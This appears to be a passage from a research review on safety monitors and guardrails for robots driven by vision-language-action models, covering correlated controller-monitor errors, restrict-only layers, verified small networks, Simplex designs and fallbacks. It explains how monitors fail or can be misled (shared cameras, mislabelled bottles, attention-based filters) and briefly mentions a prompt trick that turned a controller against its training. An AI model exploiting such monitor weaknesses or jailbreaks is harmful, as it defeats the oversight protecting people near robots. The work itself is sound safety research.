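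They illustrate common causes with an Airbus A340 that flew from Hong Kong towards London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although the other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier sent the commands. On this flight, a fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device also measured the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The controls and the alarm both relied on the same flawed idea of a healthy computer.

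A robot's monitor could fail in the same cases as its controller. If the controller supplied the action tags for LabGuard and labelled a pour as "move", that error would switch off the check for incompatible chemicals.

### What a robot's controller and monitor share

A controller and a monitor that use the same camera are affected by the same glare, steam and blind spots. Separate software does not help if both programs receive a picture in which a child's hand is hidden behind the kettle. Littlewood and Rushby mention a similar problem in aviation, a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330 used a poor algorithm to remove spikes from the data on its angle to the airflow. The algorithm had no backup, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts have diverse backups.

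The controller and monitor can also share text input, such as a map that wrongly labels the bedroom "office". Sharing a scene description saves computing time and makes the robot easier to debug, but every wrong label in it reaches both components.

A shared backbone is harder to notice. A backbone is the large pretrained network from which developers build a more specialised one. VLAs are built from VLMs, and a VLM that serves as the monitor may come from the same family as the one underlying the controller. The latent filter by Tabbara and colleagues encodes its camera images with part of π0.5. If π0.5 also controls the arm and fails to distinguish two bottles, the filter will probably fail to distinguish them too.

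Even models from different companies learn from similar data. Pictures on the web show far more lemonade than bleach in lemonade bottles, whichever company collects them. If a designer buys the monitor and the controller from different suppliers, the two won't share mistakes specific to one supplier, but they can still share mistakes that come from the common data.

### A filter that uses the controller's own attention

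*Your Model Already Knows* describes KNOWS, a filter that takes part of its input from inside the controller. KNOWS prevents a robot's hand from colliding with the objects around it, so it has to distinguish the target, which the hand is supposed to touch, from the obstacles. Other designs use a separate VLM to make this distinction, but *Your Model Already Knows* argues that such a model is too slow to run at every step. Designers therefore run it once at the start, and its answer is out of date as soon as something moves.

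KNOWS reads the attention of the VLA, numbers that indicate how strongly each part of the image influences the next action. The team ran π0.5 on four tasks, measured every attention head (one of the many units that compute these numbers), and picked the head that pointed most strongly to the target. During operation, KNOWS adds up this head's attention to each object over several frames and divides by the object's size in the image. If one object has a clear lead, KNOWS treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. A separate segmentation network tracks where the objects are, and a barrier filter corrects the command. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole filter takes about 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 steps a second.

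The table gives the average share of simulated runs with a collision. The comparison filter received the obstacle's position from the simulator at the start of each run and never updated it.

| Obstacles | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Static | 82% | 21% | 27% |

With moving obstacles, 56% of runs using KNOWS completed the task without a collision, compared with 26% of runs using the comparison filter. Using the controller's attention is therefore a sensible choice for avoiding collisions.

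KNOWS would be a bad choice for catching semantic hazards. Suppose the user asks for water and the VLA reaches for a bottle of bleach. The VLA's attention is on the bleach, so KNOWS takes the bleach as the target and removes it from the list of obstacles. The filter then exempts the one object that the VLA is wrong about. The rule for unclear attention helps when attention is split between two bottles, but not when it is concentrated on the wrong one.

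The team also recorded attention in 80 runs of longer tasks but did not use it for the filter. Early attention to the correct object was usually weaker in runs that went on to fail. When one successful run and one failed run were picked at random, the successful run had the stronger attention about 89% of the time. A monitor could use weak attention as an early warning. But the finding also means that the filter gets its worst information when the controller is doing badly, which tends to make the covariance positive.

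*Your Model Already Knows* presents this link as an advantage, because a better VLA should produce a better filter without extra training. It also acknowledges that the method's effectiveness "remains tethered to the underlying model's quality". The tracker provides some independence, since it finds the objects without the VLA. A wrong target also exempts only one object, so the hand still avoids everything else.

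### Correlated errors across language models

Recent studies of text tasks indicate how much a monitor from another company would help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

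On the second set, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight. One VLM and a text-only model from the same family gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. So a buyer can't tell from the suppliers' names whether two models are different.

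More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A designer who replaces a weak monitor with a strong one may get fewer misses, but a larger share of them may coincide with the controller's errors. The stronger monitor could still be better overall. In the example with easy and hard cases, halving the monitor's failures in both groups would also halve the joint failures.

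Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately. Answers with similar patterns compress well together. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167, and those with the least similar scored 0.086. Choosing models by this measure might halve the shared errors beyond those expected by chance, though the correlation is weak and has not been shown to be causal. Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning made almost no difference.

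Language models' errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters have equally large errors, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 67% when the errors are independent, but by only 15% when the correlation is 0.77.

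These figures are good evidence against assuming independence, but the covariance for a robot has to be measured on the robot itself. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, whereas a household needs to know how often the monitor is wrong when the controller is. The tasks also involved no cameras or robot arms, and some of the models are old.

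Engineers would make that measurement by collecting unsafe actions that the robot's own controller had proposed and counting how many the monitor passes. If the controller proposes one every 100 hours, a fleet of 100 robots would produce 300 in about two weeks. If the monitor caught all 300, that would support an upper limit of about 1% on the share it misses. People would have to find the 300 actions without relying on the monitor, because the sample would otherwise leave out the ones it missed. They would also have to repeat the test after each update to the controller, because the new version may go wrong in different cases.

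### Ways to reduce shared errors

Defenders of learned monitors argue that judging one action is easier than planning a whole task. A planner has to track the goal, the order of the steps and the state of the room, while a monitor only has to determine whether the next step is dangerous. Sha's sorting example is similar, since checking that a list is in order is simpler than sorting it.

This argument is convincing when the controller fails because the task is long or because training has taught it to follow every instruction. A monitor asked directly whether a step is dangerous can catch such errors. The argument fails when the error is about a fact that both components need. For example, the controller must identify the liquid in a bottle to plan a drink, and the monitor must identify it from the same picture to judge the pour.

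Kim and colleagues found this weakness when they used one model's answers to grade other models' answers. The grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. But this grader only compared answers, and a judge that examined each answer separately, or was told to look for dangers, might do better.

A designer can also hide the user's words from the monitor, as RoboGuard does with the model that writes its constraints. This removes one cause of shared failure but leaves others, including the map and the camera. Someone could still stick a "water" label on a bottle of bleach, and both the monitor and the controller would receive that label in the camera image.

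Using different kinds of sensors addresses the problem more directly. According to Littlewood and Rushby, nuclear plants commonly base their protection channels on physically different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model to image recognition. One of its conditions for reducing common failures is that the alternative designs fail for different reasons. Two cameras side by side do not meet this condition if a bottle is opaque, but a camera and a pH probe do, because a misleading label does not change the acidity of the contents. This remedy works only for hazards that an instrument can measure.

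The second sensor does not need to be very accurate. In the earlier example, the monitor misses 5.9% of unsafe actions overall but 43% of those that the controller proposes. Replacing the monitor with a crude sensor that misses 20% of unsafe actions, equally often in easy and hard cases, would reduce the accident rate from 2.5% to 1.2% of cases. However, the crude sensor's miss rate on an ordinary benchmark would be more than three times the monitor's.

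Using both would be safer still, but a robot that stops whenever either one flags an action also stops for the false alarms of both. If each blocks 5% of safe actions, together they block between 5%, if their false alarms overlap completely, and 10%, if they never overlap. Littlewood and Rushby point out the same drawback in reactors, where a second shutdown channel reduces missed shutdowns but can add needless ones.

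### Safety layers as slices of cheese

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, an undated web page about its robot models, compares the company's safety framework to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. The slices are semantic, physical and operational safeguards. Each has holes, but together they help prevent accidents, because a hazard has to pass through all of them to cause one.

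Adding a layer cannot increase the chance that a hazard gets past every layer, provided the new layer does not disturb the others. How much it reduces that chance depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose there are three layers, each of which fails half the time in the hardest 10% of cases and 1% of the time in the rest. If their failures were fully independent, all three would fail together in 0.02% of cases. If the same cases are hard for all three, and their failures are independent only within the hard and easy groups, they fail together in 1.25% of cases, about 60 times as often.

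Some of Google DeepMind's safety layers may fail in the same cases. The company says its models can detect people who enter the robot's working area and are designed to stop work when that happens, but adds that this feature is part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". If the model that moves the arm also has to notice the person, one error in perception can both cause the dangerous motion and prevent the stop. A laser scanner that cuts the power when something crosses a line on the floor would be a much more independent layer, because it does not use the model.

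A safety layer also helps only with the hazards it can detect. When a robot gently pours bleach into a glass, the physical layer offers no protection, which leaves only semantic safeguards and operational ones, such as a locked cupboard for the bleach. Designers should therefore count the layers separately for each hazard and check whether those that apply depend on the same camera, labels or model.

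## Designs that try to keep the trusted part small

A monitor that keeps bleach out of drinking glasses needs a labeller to identify both, and nobody can currently verify a labeller that recognises almost anything. Designers can still choose which guarantees depend on the labeller, and they can replace some of its labels with information from barcodes, locks or people.

### A layer that can only forbid

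A restrict-only layer is an untrusted component that may remove permitted actions but never add any. For each state x of the robot, let G(x) be the actions that the geometric envelope permits, and S(x) the actions that a learned layer permits after interpreting the scene. The controller's commands reach the motors only if they are in both sets:

A(x) = G(x) ∩ S(x)

Every action in the overlap belongs to G(x), whatever S(x) contains. If the learned layer mistakes a knife for a spoon, the arm may hand the knife to a child, but it will still keep to its speed limit and avoid hitting her. No error in S(x) can break the geometric guarantee, as long as two conditions hold.

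- S cannot alter G. The learned layer must not be able to write to the envelope's limits, map or memory, and the envelope must not take any input from it. The barrier filter that Hu and colleagues built for VLAs fails this condition, because a VLM names the obstacle to avoid. KNOWS fails it too, because the controller's attention decides which object the hand may touch.
- A fallback inside G always exists, and S cannot veto it. If the learned layer rejects every action, the overlap is empty and the robot still has to do something. The monitor therefore keeps at least one safe action ready and uses it when the overlap is empty or the learned layer answers too late.

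*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for self-driving cars. The proof assumes that the monitor's check never passes an unsafe action, that the car starts in a region where the monitor can always produce a safe action that keeps the car there, and that the car stays within the conditions the check was designed for. Under these assumptions, the monitor's output is always safe because it is either an action that has passed the check or the fallback. The proof still holds if a learned layer is added that only discards some of the checked actions.

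The same principle works for numerical limits. Kim and colleagues describe a robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. Their monitor would raise the required clearance from 0.3 metres to 1.0 metre because the pan is hot. If the learned layer may only raise the clearance, the ordinary 0.3-metre limit still applies when that layer fails to notice the heat. But the guarantee still covers only the 0.3 metres. If the label "hot" appears when the child is already 0.6 metres away, the robot immediately breaks the new limit and may have no way to restore the clearance.

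A restrict-only design gives no guarantee against semantic hazards. A learned layer that permits everything meets both conditions, so the theorem still holds even if the robot pours bleach into a glass. How often such hazards get through depends on the learned layer's miss rate. Even the certificate that Ravichandran and colleagues give for CORE is only probabilistic.

The design is useful mainly because engineers can add or update a labeller without repeating the geometric proof. A bad update can make the robot useless or let semantic hazards through, but it cannot make the arm move faster than before.

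### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is usually a good fallback for a robot that might hit something, although an arm without brakes can drop its load when the power goes off. For semantic hazards, stopping is often the wrong response. Because the learned layer cannot override the fallback, it cannot prevent one that is geometrically safe but harmful in context.

If a small child runs up to a robot carrying a knife across the kitchen, freezing the arm may leave the blade at the height of the child's face, within her reach. It would be better to draw the knife in and raise it. Kim and colleagues make the same point about the hot pan, where a fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it holds the pan. They would let the robot carry the pan more slowly, by another route and to a more distant surface, as long as the geometric filter can maintain the clearance.

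If the monitor interrupts a pour by freezing the robot, the jug stays tilted and the liquid keeps running. The obvious fallback, turning the jug upright, stops the flow without any scene interpretation, but if the jug holds bleach, the glass now contains some. The robot then has to keep people away from the glass or warn somebody, and it can do neither if the monitor has shut it down. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

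A robot that detects it is in a private bedroom prolongs the intrusion by standing still. It would do better to close its camera shutter and leave the way it came, navigating with its laser scanner. If someone has shut the door behind it, the best remaining option may be to stay put with the shutter closed and announce its presence.

Some recent systems retreat instead of stopping. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) makes the arm retrace its recent motion and then returns control to the unchanged VLA, without needing a learned recovery policy. *SafeLoop* (2026) uses a learned predictor to forecast hazards to the robot's body and to objects, and can send the arm back to a waypoint recorded as safe. Retracing makes sense when an arm has moved to the wrong place, because the path was clear a moment ago. It is riskier when a child has just stepped into that path, and it cannot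 undo actions such as pouring bleach into a glass.

A robot can also choose its fallback by interpreting the scene. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, describe a system called FORTRESS that prepares escape routes in advance:

1. During normal operation, a VLM marks possible refuges in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs for a drone, and the system stores their positions.
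2. A language model lists broad kinds of failure, such as "near human".
3. The system compares descriptions of nearby places with that list. A place counts as unsafe if its description is unusually close to one of the failures, compared with descriptions from earlier safe operation.
4. When a monitor raises an alarm, a planner looks for a path to a stored refuge that avoids the unsafe places.

This lets a robot treat a ladder as harmless and a person on a ladder as a hazard. On data from a legged robot in a room under construction, the best version caught 82% of the unsafe descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. Two other versions, which differed only in the model that compared the descriptions, caught 59% and 51%. A different model was best on each of the three data sets, so a designer would need test data from the robot's own site to choose one. Ganai and colleagues also report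 that the VLM sometimes picks refuges near people or cars.

FORTRESS makes the fallback more sensible but also makes it depend on learned perception, so the safe response can fail for the same reason as the original plan. In a home, it may be better to attach a fixed fallback to each risky action and check that it is available before starting. The robot would pick up a knife only if a knife block is within reach, tilt a jug only if there is room to turn it upright again, and enter a room only if it has a clear way out. A Simplex monitor applies the same test to a moving arm by checking whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe. Fixed fallbacks work only for changes the designer foresaw, and the robot must refuse some harmless tasks because no fallback is available.

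### Lists of permitted actions

Most of the monitors described so far block what they recognise as dangerous. A designer can instead let the robot do only what the monitor recognises as safe. The robot would then refuse to pour from an unfamiliar bottle.

The difference depends on what the labeller does with things it can't identify. Suppose it gives these answers when the robot is about to fill a drinking glass:

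| Real contents | "Bleach" | "Water" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Water | 1% | 80% | 19% |

With a list of forbidden liquids, the monitor blocks only "bleach", so it misses 10% of the bleach and blocks 1% of the water. With a list of permitted liquids, it allows only "water", so it misses 2% of the bleach and blocks 20% of the water. The gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate shrinks from 89 percentage points to 78. The permitted list therefore adds no information about the bottle. It changes the errors on "unknown" from misses to false alarms, which is worthwhile when a miss can poison somebody and a false alarm means that people have to fetch their own water.

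Several dangerous errors remain:

- The labeller gives a dangerous thing a permitted name, as with the bleach in a lemonade bottle.
- The labeller gets the destination wrong. Water is permitted in a saucepan, but the pan on the hob contains hot oil.
- The labels are right but the entry leaves out something that matters. A hospital robot brings a glass of water to a patient who must not drink before surgery.

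To avoid the last error, an entry has to describe a whole situation, including the object, the action, the destination and the recipient. Each detail adds something the monitor has to recognise, so the robot refuses more often.

How much usefulness the robot loses depends on where it works. Suppose a household makes 100 requests a day and the list covers 80 of them. If each task involves two objects and the labeller recognises each one 90% of the time, the robot completes about 65 and refuses 35. A robot that moves 12 known products around a hospital store would lose much less.

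Asking a person recovers some of the lost tasks. One prompt in *CATWAY* (2026) tells a language model what each decision costs. If the instruction is clear and permitted, executing it costs 0, asking costs 1 and refusing costs 4. If it is unsafe or not permitted, the costs are 20, 2 and 0. Suppose these are the only two possibilities, and p is the probability that the instruction is unsafe. The expected costs are then

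- execute: 20p
- ask: 1 + p
- refuse: 4(1 − p)

Executing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1/19, or about 5%. Asking has the lowest from there up to 60%, and refusing above that. These losses might suit a robot that occasionally puts a book on the wrong shelf, but a loss of 20 is far too low for an unsafe action that could seriously injure somebody. If that loss were 1,000 instead, the robot should start asking once p exceeds 0.1%. It would then have to tell a risk of one in 2,000 from one in 500, which would require the language model's stated confidence to be very well calibrated.

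### Facts that need no learned perception

Some of the facts a permitted list depends on can come from sources simpler than a neural network. These sources' failures are easier to understand, but many of the failures are caused by people's actions.

A barcode on a bottle identifies the product, and a short program can look it up. If the code is dirty or missing, the monitor can refuse the pour, which is only an inconvenience. The greater danger is that somebody fills an empty water bottle with bleach, because a working reader will still identify it as water. The robot can also mistakenly scan the bottle behind the one it is holding, though a short-range reader in the gripper makes this less likely.

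Tools can carry an electronic chip that the gripper reads when it closes around the handle. The monitor can then identify the cook's knife and apply stricter limits to the speed and direction of the blade. The chip reader cannot distinguish a knife without a chip from a spoon without one. Either the monitor must treat every unregistered object as possibly sharp, or people must keep unregistered knives away from the robot. Somebody could also register a tool under the wrong name, and the error would persist until a person noticed it.

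Locks are simpler still. A robot without a key to the cleaning cupboard cannot take out the bleach, so no component has to recognise the bottle. But somebody has to put the bleach back and lock the cupboard. A switch on the door can detect an open cupboard but not a bottle left on the counter. A lock on a bedroom door also shuts the robot out when the person inside has fallen, and it gives no protection from a robot already in the room.

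Permission to enter a room can be a message, such as "the robot may enter the bedroom until 9 p.m.", with a digital signature that only the resident's phone can produce. Checking the signature is a small, well-understood computation. This would distinguish a resident's permission on Monday from her refusal on Tuesday, as long as she uses the phone. The signature proves which phone signed the message but not who was holding it. Someone could also record a message and resend it later unless each message has a serial number and an expiry time. If the resident changes her mind while the network is down, the robot still holds a valid permission. Permissions that last five minutes and need renewal would limit that problem, because the robot would have to leave soon after losing contact.

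Human approval can supply facts that no sensor has, such as whether the owner still wants an old ring. It fails when the person relies on the robot's label. If the labeller has mislabelled another liquid as water, someone who hears "May I pour the water into the glass?" from the next room will probably say yes without catching the mistake. "What is in this bottle?" is a better question because it makes the person look. People also approve requests without thinking when they get too many, and sometimes nobody is at home to ask.

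These sources work best alongside a learned labeller in a restrict-only arrangement, where the robot pours only if both the barcode and the labeller identify the liquid as safe. A refilled bottle then causes an accident only if the labeller is wrong too. A workplace can also check its procedures by testing randomly chosen bottles, though few households would do this. If 300 bottles are tested and all match their barcodes, staff can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the stock does not match its barcode.

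### FEARL: proofs about simple sensors

Engineers can also shrink the component that needs a proof. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a system that splits the robot's controller into two networks. A large network compresses the camera images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from the context and simple sensor readings, such as laser distances or the robot's position.

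Corsi and colleagues then verify only the small network. For a safety rule, they define a region R of sensor readings, such as "an obstacle is close ahead", and a set of actions that are unsafe there, such as "forward". With s for the sensor readings and z for the context, the property to prove is:

if s is in R, the small network never chooses an unsafe action, for any z

The property has to hold for every possible context, so it doesn't depend on what the large network perceives or hallucinates. The verification software divides the possible inputs into a certified region, where the property holds, and an uncertified region. When an input falls in the certified region, the robot carries out the small network's action unchanged. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

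The table gives the results in simulation. With the shield on, no robot broke a safety rule in any of the tasks.

| Task | Inputs certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, VLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

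Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and engineers have to do it only once, before deployment. Most of the robots lost little performance. The exception was the indoor robot with the VLA, whose success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield changed only about 1% of its actions. A real indoor robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and a collision rate of 27.8% without it. Its success rate was 61.1% either way. Eighteen runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to about 15% with the shield.

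Certification is also slightly weaker than it sounds, because the verifier relies partly on sampling. In most of the experiments, it aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is wrongly certified. That 0.5% is a share of possible inputs rather than of the robot's time, so Corsi and colleagues bound the rate of violations by multiplying it by the size of the certified region and by a factor for how heavily the robot concentrates its time in particular states. If that factor were 10, the proof would bound the outdoor robot's violation rate at about 4%, although the measured rate was zero.

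FEARL leaves out semantic hazards, such as Corsi and colleagues' example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table. The proof is so strong because its rules must hold for every context, but this also means they cannot depend on anything the large network has recognised. For example, the rule "move slowly when holding a knife" would have to become "always move slowly".

Tags could help here. If a chip in the handle signals that the gripper holds a registered knife, engineers could include that simple sensor reading in s. A line across a bedroom doorway fits even more easily, because the outdoor robot's rules already concern its position and direction. The proof would cover the rule about the knife, but the household would still be responsible for registering its knives.

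### Synergistic Simplex: letting the learned part relax the monitor

An earlier monitor for cars by Bansal and colleagues, who include Lui Sha, the inventor of the Simplex architecture, stops the car whenever it detects a nearby obstacle that the learned perception has missed. It uses a classical laser-based detector, and engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance to guarantee detection. From this they derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the detector cannot identify lanes, so the car also brakes for obstacles in the next lane.

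Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the monitor and the learned planner. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the planner the violated constraint, such as the position of an obstacle. The planner then proposes another action, and the monitor brakes only if that one also fails the check. This feedback cannot weaken the guarantee, because the new action has to pass the same check.

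In the other direction, the learned component gives the monitor the lane positions. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the monitor only releases the throttle, and it ignores obstacles further away. A learned output therefore permits driving that the monitor would otherwise have prevented, so this is not a restrict-only design. Safety standards normally prohibit this use of unverifiable information.

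Bansal and colleagues argue that the monitor may use the lane detector if the lane detector and the obstacle detector are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. A failure of the obstacle detector alone still cannot cause a collision. If the lane detector fails, the car might drift into oncoming traffic anyway, and the old monitor did not protect against that either. They prohibit the monitor from using anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and the monitor.

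Synergistic Simplex is less safe than the old monitor when both detectors fail. Suppose a lane fault makes the car drive unsafely 10% of the time, an unmonitored obstacle fault does so 50% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor 50% of the time. With both faults present, the paper's formulas give a failure probability of 10% with the old monitor, 32.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 55% with no monitor. Such double faults may not be rare. In the simulated car, one end-to-end network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same sensors, so fog could degrade both even though neither output depends on the other.

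In the simulations, Bansal and colleagues ran each design ten times and made the learned driver miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unmonitored car crashed every time and the monitored cars never did. When it was in the next lane, no car crashed. The car finished its route in one run of ten with the old monitor and in seven with the new one. In a separate test of the link to the planner, the car replanned and finished in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

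The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and it covers whether an obstacle exists but not what it is. A similar household design might let the arm push through a curtain because a neural network labels it "curtain". That would make the robot more useful, but a wrong label could make the arm push into a person standing behind a sheet. The argument about lanes would not apply here, because nothing else the robot does depends on that label being right. The link from the monitor back to the planner seems the better idea to borrow for a kitchen.

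### Outside the controller or inside it

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues argue that robots driven by large pretrained models need safety modules outside the model. The modules should share no parameters or training objectives with the model, and every command should have to pass through them. Their design has a decision gate, which rejects plans that are unsafe in context and requests a new plan or clarification, and an action gate, which enforces physical limits on each command. Engineers could test and replace each module without retraining the others.

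Kim and colleagues' strongest argument is that nothing stops a model trained to be safe when its training fails. That is a good reason to put an action gate outside the model, and it makes an external check on decisions worth having too. But it does not show that engineers can verify the decision gate, which needs the same kind of labeller as the monitors described earlier. Kim and colleagues concede that a gate built on large pretrained models may not be independent of the controller. They propose an architecture and work through scenarios, which cannot settle how much the decision gate would help.

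Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, also call for layered guardrails that take context into account. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they recommend written rules for the models, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes safety information. Their co-author Hamed Hassani says, "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". The rules and training data act on the model itself, so they don't make it any easier to verify. Another co-author, Barez, proposes no-entry zones and an emergency brake, which fit the restrict-only pattern.

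Adding layers also doesn't automatically strengthen the guarantee. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that systems built on foundation models lack a unifying theory of how guarantees combine across layers. The restrict-only rule is a small exception, since it preserves a guarantee one layer already has.

The alternative is to train the controller so that it rarely proposes anything dangerous. One of several methods is constrained learning, used by SafeVLA, a system that Chen and colleagues cite. It generally means rewarding a model for completing tasks while holding its average rate of unsafe events below a limit. Training allows better fallbacks than a monitor does. A controller trained to avoid the danger can leave the knife in the drawer while the child is in the kitchen, whereas a monitor may have to intervene when the robot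 is already holding it in the air. Training also adds no delay and doesn't require a second model to interpret the scene.

Chen and colleagues' retraining of π0 cut completed dangerous trials on the real arm by a factor of about 100. But an average over training scenes doesn't set an upper limit on the rate in a new kitchen, and Kim and colleagues note that real-world data rarely contain catastrophic failures from which a model could learn. A user can also try to prompt the controller to act against its training, as the film-script trick showed.

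Training and monitoring therefore work better together than either does alone, though the combined benefit is probably smaller than the product of their separate benefits. A monitor that misses one unsafe action in six cuts accidents by a factor of six, and if its errors were unrelated to those of the retrained π0, the two together would cut them by a factor of 600. But in simulation, the retrained π0 mostly failed on pairs of tasks that look and sound alike, which are likely to be hard for a learned monitor too. A barcode or a chip in a knife's handle doesn't depend on how things look, so it may add more protection in these cases than a second model.
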